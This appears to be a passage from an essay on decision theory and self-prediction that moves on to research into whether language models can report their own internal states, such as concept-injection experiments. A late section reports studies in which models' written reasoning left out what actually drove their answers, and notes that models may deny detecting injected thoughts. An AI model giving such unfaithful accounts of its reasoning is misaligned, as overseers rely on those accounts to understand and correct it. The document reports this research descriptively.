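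Huttegger drops one of the assumptions that Skyrms shared with Eells and finds plausible models in which evidential deliberation does lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On his account, evidential and causal decision theory can still conflict, but only when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

### A gap between deciding and doing

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed another way for the theory to use self-knowledge. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he recommended choosing acts that are ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if, assuming your final decision is to do it, doing it is at least as good as doing anything else.

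Suppose Marta has decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem and is therefore 90% sure that it contains $1 million. If her act gives her no further evidence about its contents, taking only that box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so her decision isn't ratifiable. If she has instead decided to take both, she is only 10% sure of the million. Taking both is then worth $101,000 and taking one is worth $100,000, so this decision is ratifiable.

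To make these comparisons, she has to imagine deciding on one box and then taking both. This makes sense only if the decision and the act are separate events and something, such as a slip or a change of mind, could come between them. Mele's account of decisions allows for this, since it holds that an intention can exist before the act and fail to produce it. Marta chose her job two days before signing, which left more time for something to intervene than there is between deciding to flex a wrist and flexing it.

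The calculation above also requires that the predictor foresaw her decision but not any slip in carrying it out. In that case, taking both boxes after deciding on one gives her no new evidence about the money. If he foresaw slips as well, taking both would suggest that the closed box was empty. Ratifiability therefore depends on whether the predictor's forecast matches the decision or the act. An investigator with a brain scanner would similarly have to determine whether a signal predicted Marta's decision or only her movement.

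Sometimes no option is ratifiable. If Marta decides to go to Aleppo, Death will be there and she would do better in Damascus, but if she decides on Damascus, she would do better in Aleppo.

### Being paid to intend

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), the reward depends on the decision, not on the act. A billionaire offers Marta a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, the money will be in her account by the time she is due to drink. She can keep it without drinking. The rules forbid tricks such as hiring someone to punish her if she doesn't drink.

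Suppose Marta values the money at 100 and avoiding the illness at 5. If she intends to drink, she ends up with 95 if she then drinks and 100 if she doesn't, both far better than nothing. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or have missed it, so drinking will only make her ill. At midnight she therefore expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how she could intend to do something she is confident she won't do.

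Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would pay, and that they need reasons to do what they intend. Marta misses out on the million because she foresees that she would change her mind. Someone who didn't foresee this could sincerely intend to drink the toxin, collect the money and then pour the toxin away.

The puzzle also depends on the scanner detecting the brain event that implements the decision. If it detected only the inner speech that usually goes with a decision, Marta could win by silently saying "I'll drink it" with enough conviction.

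Arbital discusses a similar case, Parfit's Hitchhiker. A selfish driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if you will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He is very good at reading faces, so you can't lie to him, and he may ask whether you are secretly planning to change your mind. Once you are safe, you have no selfish reason to pay, and if you know this about yourself, he will see it and drive away. Logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory, recommends paying, because a decision procedure that led you to refuse would have left you in the desert. Someone who reasoned this way about the toxin would intend to drink it, then drink it, and end up with 95.

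Whether this is rational depends on whether Marta should judge an act by what it achieves at the time or by the results of being someone who would do it. She earns more in both cases if she uses the second standard, but it requires her to drink a toxin when nothing she still wants depends on drinking it.

### Can someone who is deliberating predict what she will choose?

Marta needed a credence about her own choice in Damascus. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that people shouldn't have such credences while they deliberate. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person doesn't give any of the options she is choosing among a probability of 0 or 1, while the strong thesis is that she doesn't give them probabilities at all.

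Spohn's argument for the strong thesis relies on bets. Take Marta's original values of 76 for the start-up and 70 for the hospital, and suppose someone offers her a bet that she will take the hospital job. If the bet costs 20 and pays 30, she should accept it and take the hospital job, because she ends up with 80. If it costs 10 and pays 15, she should refuse, because the same plan gets her only 75. Both bets offer the same odds, since each costs two-thirds of its prize. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on how much she would gain, not on the odds, so we can't infer from it how probable she thinks it is that she will take the hospital job.

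Levi supposes that Marta prefers the start-up and can buy a ticket that pays £100 if she takes the job there. She controls both the purchase and the choice of job, so she should be willing to pay any price up to £100. If her credence that she will take the job is the highest fraction of the prize that she would pay for the ticket, it must be 1. She would then be certain that she will take the job, and on Levi's view an option she is certain she won't take isn't available to her. Taking the start-up job would be her only available option, so principles of rational choice, which are supposed to rule out some of the available options, could not rule out any.

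Rabinowicz replies that Marta may be willing to buy the ticket and take the job without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi answers that Marta cannot have such a doubt, because if buying the ticket and taking the job is one of her options, she must believe that she will do both if she chooses to.

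Levi may be right about this, but his argument still depends on credences being betting rates. Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk and other cases are good reasons to reject that. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek adds an example of a bet that would change the credence it was meant to measure. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

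Hájek also thinks the strong thesis has strange consequences. Someone could be 50% sure on Monday that she will order red wine on Tuesday, lose this credence when she starts to deliberate, though she has learned nothing that justifies dropping it, and get a new one when she has decided. In another example, a person is choosing between jobs at two universities when one of them raises its salary offer by $10,000. It seems natural for her to become more confident that she will go there, even if she is still deliberating. He adds, following James Joyce, that her own volition gives her evidence about her choice that nobody else has.

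Levi's considered position is more moderate than the strong thesis that it is always incoherent to have a credence about one's own choice. He claims only that such a credence would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Spohn likewise says that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is.

The Damascus case is a counterexample to the claim that people never need credences about their own choices to make a decision. Marta's credence about where Death is waiting depends on her credence about where she will go, and without it she can't use causal decision theory to calculate what either city is worth. Rabinowicz suggests a more ordinary use for such credences. People can save time by not thinking hard about options they are unlikely to take. For most choices, though, Levi and Spohn seem to be right that such credences aren't needed. For example, Marta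 could work out what each job was worth without asking which she would pick.

Liu and Price defend the thesis by linking it to transparency, Evans's idea that people answer questions about their own minds by looking at the world. If someone asks Marta on Monday how likely she is to take the start-up job, she may think about the jobs and make up her mind before she answers. A defender of the strong thesis might also adopt a suggestion, discussed by Rabinowicz, that one part of the mind keeps the credence while another chooses without using it. In that case, a brain signal could represent how likely Marta was to take the job without playing any part in her deliberation.

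### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can prove things about its own program may have a worse problem. Suppose a program that values only money has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take the five, I get 5" and "if I take the ten, I get 10". It then takes the note with the higher proven value, but it can still end up with the five.

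In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the program will in fact take the five, then "if I take the ten, I get 0" is true, simply because it won't take the ten. Call the following statement S: "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." The trouble arises if the search finds a proof of S before it finds anything better:

1. If the program proves S, it takes the five, since 5 is more than 0.
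2. If it takes the five, it gets 5 and doesn't take the ten, so both parts of S are true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program can prove this by studying its own code.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can prove S itself.
5. So the program proves S and takes the five.

Every statement in this argument is true. The program goes wrong because it uses "if I take the ten, I get 0" as a guide to what would happen if it took the ten, when the statement is true only because the program won't take the ten.

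A similar problem can arise with probabilities. Evidential decision theory evaluates taking the ten by how likely each outcome is given that the agent takes it. The usual formula for these conditional probabilities divides by the probability that the agent takes the ten. If the agent is already certain that it won't, that probability is zero and the result is undefined. The agent could then assume that the ten is worthless and never find out otherwise. This is a good reason to accept the weak thesis, whether or not one accepts the strong one.

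Jessica Taylor proposes that the agent start from beliefs about what follows from each of its possible actions, and that these be beliefs it could test by acting. "If I take the ten, I get 10" is such a belief, because the agent could take the ten and see. To allow for the fact that the agent is a physical thing, Taylor adds the belief that it runs on a particular computer, so that whatever it chooses, the computer does. The reasoning then goes:

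1. If I choose the ten, this computer chooses the ten.
2. If this computer chooses the ten, it will pick up the $10 note.
3. If it picks up the $10 note, I get 10.

The same steps give 5 for taking the five, so the agent takes the ten. It never tries to predict its choice from its code. Taylor calls this rule subjective implication decision theory. An agent that follows it also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the agent believes that the closed box contains the million if and only if it will take that box alone.

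The proposal gives the right answer as long as the agent considers only these beliefs. But the "if" in them is still the "if" of logic, and Taylor later acknowledged that, by default, misleading conditionals cause the same problem for this rule. Taylor's remedy is to instruct the agent to take an action at once if it ever proves that it won't take that action. The proof that led to the five required the agent to show that it wouldn't take the ten. With the extra instruction, an agent that proved this would take the ten, making the proof wrong. So an agent whose reasoning is sound will never find a proof that it won't take the ten.

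The instruction works by keeping the agent from knowing its decision too early. Without it, the program could have correctly reported "I'm going to take the five" before it took anything. But the program took the five because of what it had proved about itself, so the report would not have come from detecting a decision it had already made.

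## Can language models report their own internal states?

The program that took the $5 note was easy to investigate because anyone could read its code and see why it chose as it did. Marta's brain is harder to investigate, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are somewhere in between. Researchers can read every number inside a language model, but they often don't know what the numbers mean.

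A language model uses the text so far to calculate the probability of each possible next token, which is often a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each calculation goes through dozens of layers, and the numbers passed from one layer to the next are the model's activations. These are the internal states that a report might match. Researchers can record them, change a few and rerun the model on exactly the same text, but they can't rerun one of Marta's decisions under identical conditions. With a model, they can therefore test whether changing a state changes the report to match, which is the hardest of the four tests of a match to carry out on people.

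Language models learn from text that includes many people's accounts of their own thinking, so they can produce a convincing account that has nothing to do with their activations. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which a model generating text does not do.

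None of this research settles whether models are conscious. A system could report its internal states perfectly and still experience nothing, just as a fuel gauge tracks the fuel level. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which reports the best-known experiments in this field, leaves the question open.

### The thermometer

Comșa and Shanahan call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each word. The network gives each possible word a score s, and the word's probability is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the only possible words are "largest", with a score of 2, and "loneliest", with a score of 0. The program picks "largest" 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5,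 but only 79% of the time at 1.5.

In one experiment, Gemini Pro 1.0 was asked to write a sentence about elephants, then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents and answered "high". These answers fit the definition of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer, though other runs gave wrong answers.

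Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this makes introspection too easy. Suppose you have a fever, and someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can now correctly report your fever, and the fever helped to cause your report, but you haven't introspected. For a report to count as introspection, they require the process behind it to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They limit the amount of computation because nothing in a model is strictly private, and a researcher with enough computing power could work out from the activations whatever the model could report.

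In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same sentence and the request that produced it.

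This is good evidence that the models based their judgments on the sentence, but temperature is an odd thing to test because the program applies it after the network has calculated its scores. The network's only evidence of the temperature is the text already written, which an outsider can read too. The models might still have privileged access to other states. For the matching problem, though, the stricter definition is more useful, because a report based on reading one's own sentence is evidence about the sentence, much as Marta's report would be evidence about her inner speech if Carruthers is right.

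Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, go further and require the report to come from a state that represents another state, not merely one that varies with it. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size. Even if the message were very reliable, they wouldn't count it as self-monitoring. But matching a report to an internal state may not require this much. If the message reliably follows one internal state and no other, we know which state it tracks, whether or not the program represents that state as its own.

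### Reports about choices

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for instance whether their answer to a question would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model predicted it, even when the second had been trained on examples of that behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks.

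Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also make such predictions by simulation. It could work out the answer it would give and then report one feature of it. People may do something similar when they are asked what they will choose and make up their minds in order to answer.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) looked for the same advantage in models' reports of their linguistic knowledge. A model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can compare its answers about grammar with the probabilities it gives to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. According to Lindsey, they found that models predict each other better the more similar they are, and that a model predicts itself no better than this pattern would lead us to expect. A twin might predict Marta's choices very well for the same reason. This suggests that checking whether a model predicts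 itself better than one other model does is a weak test of self-access, though it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who trained their models for the task.

Neither experiment asked *why* a model chooses as it does. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues did so in *Self-Interpretability*, with a design close to the one Morris and colleagues used on people choosing homes. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, new preferences:

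1. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth" chose between flats, for example, and "Thor" between refrigerators.
2. For each character, they drew random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, such as size and ceiling height.
3. They trained the models on 50 choices per character, without ever showing them the weights.
4. They had the models make new choices and estimated from these the weights the models had really learned.
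5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

The learned weights were close to the intended ones (r = 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini). Reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually like. Versions without the training did little or no better than chance (0.10 and −0.01). The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both.

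Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. In another experiment, this training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had not been specially trained to have.

These are the most impressive results about decisions, but they don't show where the reports come from. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may separately teach it to describe Macbeth correctly, in which case the description would be accurate even if it had no connection to what happens when the model chooses. Researchers could test this by changing activations during a choice to alter the decision weights, without further training, and checking whether the report changed too. Like people's reports of their weights, these reports aren't about any single decision event.

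### Reports about confidence

Lindsey reviews several studies of whether models know what they know. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models give fairly well calibrated probabilities to their answers if the question has the right format, and that models can be trained to predict whether they know an answer. Another team trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to express calibrated uncertainty in words.

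A model's report of its confidence can be well calibrated without coming from the state that produces the answer. In one model, the mechanism that recognises whether a name is familiar seemed to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about the person. A model like this could express confidence because the name was familiar, then get the facts wrong. People make the same mistake when a familiar question makes them feel that they know the answer.

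Singh and colleagues found a related problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on the strength of a model's beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon's team gave models false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured from the activations how strongly the model's stored fact ("Paris") competed with the new claim. After seeing some examples, the models could predict these measurements to some extent. Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of the stored fact correctly 48% of the time. But a simple classifier was right 57% of the time when given only the model's representations of the individual words "France" and "Rome", before any processing of the sentence. The model may therefore have based its predictions on the words, perhaps on how common they are, rather than on its own degree of belief.

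### Reports about an injected concept

Lindsey avoided this difficulty by changing the internal state without changing the text. For the concept "bread", the procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Record the model's activations when it has just read "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
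3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Meanwhile, at one layer, replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The influence must also be internal, so a model doesn't qualify if it infers that something is wrong from its own rambling about bread. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. Suppose an injected concept makes a model likely to say "love". If asked what it is thinking about, it may say "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become a probable word, without recognizing its state. Asking whether there *is* an injected thought makes this shortcut less likely, because the concept itself doesn't supply the answer "yes".

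Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought and named the right concept, both before using the word in any other way. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 and the other publicly available Claude models never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

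A model's report about its internal state sometimes reflects an intervention on its activations, a link that most studies of people cannot show. Usually, though, the report does not reflect the intervention, and it is much less clear that the model detects *which* concept is present.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large downloadable models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When garbled answers were excluded, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly identified the concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for identification. Neither model claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

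Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", and Llama also guessed "apple" more than any other wrong word. If the models had weakly detected the content, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something has affected them and invent an explanation.

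The correct guesses may not come from detecting the content either, since injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the concept's name earlier in the conversation. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detection by at most 11.4, which suggests that identification and detection rely on different processes.

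They also found that some of the detections were probably just a tendency to say yes. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to claim that *another* model had received a thought as to claim that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received a thought, so this tendency doesn't explain all the detections, but the raw detection rates exaggerate how many are left to explain.

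In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues traced the mechanisms behind a possible case of introspection, in which Gemma 3 27B reports that a concept has been injected into its activations. When the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought, one group of features promotes the answer "no" by default. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress this group, allowing the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, and the model names the concept using mostly separate mechanisms in later layers. Before chatbot training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to distinguish the two cases first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

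Training can also hide the ability, since teaching chatbots to refuse some requests may make them deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. A denial is therefore weak evidence that the model did not detect the injection. Wording also affects accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although a similar document helped a Qwen model.

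Singh and colleagues tested what the models detect. On some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly denied any manipulation. The models seem to respond to irregularity in general.

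This objection is convincing against the claim that models detect *injections*, but weaker against the claim that they detect something about their own state. An instruction to be obsessed with bread also changes the activations, and a person who suddenly can't stop thinking about bread may know this without knowing whether a drug or an advertisement caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could lack information about where its states came from. But "I detect an injected thought" still fits many internal events about equally well, so matching the report to one of them fails the test of ruling out rivals. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

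### What a model is ready to say

An injected concept is an artificial state. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to find naturally occurring states that a model could report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces their method, the Jacobian lens. It measures how an activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

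Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations work like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious access in people. According to that theory, most processing in the brain is automatic, and only what enters the workspace is available for report and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) respond to the paper from the perspective of that theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their questions led the Anthropic team to revise its report while the two were writing their response.

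If the tool works, it could narrow the search for the states behind a report. But a model can be ready to say "bread" without being ready to say "I am thinking about bread", for example when it is about to write a recipe. Finding a concept also wouldn't show what the model had decided, since a model weighing up Marta's job offers would presumably be ready to mention both the hospital and the start-up.

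### Did it mean to say that?

One of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on decisions. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind, but fills in the model's answer, for example "bread". When the experimenter asks whether it meant to say that, the model usually says it was an accident. But if the experimenter injects "bread" into the activations before the filled-in word, Claude Opus 4.1 more often says it was intentional and makes up a reason.

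Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the answer, didn't have the same effect. The model's report about its intention therefore depends partly on an earlier internal state with the right content. The text is the same in both conditions, so outward evidence can't explain the difference, unlike in the choice blindness experiments.

Still, the injected state is a thought of bread, not a decision to say "bread". From that thought, a model could infer that it had probably meant to say "bread", just as Rimkevičius thinks people infer decisions from mental images. The report is also false, because the experimenter chose the word. The experiment shows that the report depends on an earlier state, but not that this state is an intention.

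### When the answer is fixed

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose Marta asks one which job to take, and it writes a page comparing the jobs and then recommends the start-up. The model might have been bound to recommend the start-up before it wrote a word, even though the page looks like deliberation leading to a decision.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and largely ignored it for others. If the answer doesn't change, it may have been fixed early, though the model might also have reached it by two different routes.

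Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right likewise didn't mention position when they explained their choice.

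Even if researchers could predict the recommendation from activations at the top of the page, they might be detecting only a leaning, as with early brain activity. A better test would be to add a fact halfway down, such as the start-up losing its main customer. If that fact would have changed the recommendation at the top of the page but doesn't change it halfway down, the answer was fixed somewhere in between. Peixoto and colleagues tested monkeys in much the same way by adding extra motion, but with a model, researchers could repeat the test at every point on the page.

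An answer can also change while a model is computing a single word. On trials where the models denied detecting an injected thought, Lederman and Mahowald estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from each layer's activations. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection, but later layers lowered them again, so someone who treated the middle layers' result as the decision would have misjudged which way the answer was going.

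The decision may not be complete even at the last layer. Suppose that layer gives "start-up" a probability of 0.7 and "hospital" 0.3, and a program outside the network then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. If the random draw is the decision event, the model has access to the result only when the chosen word is fed back to it as input.
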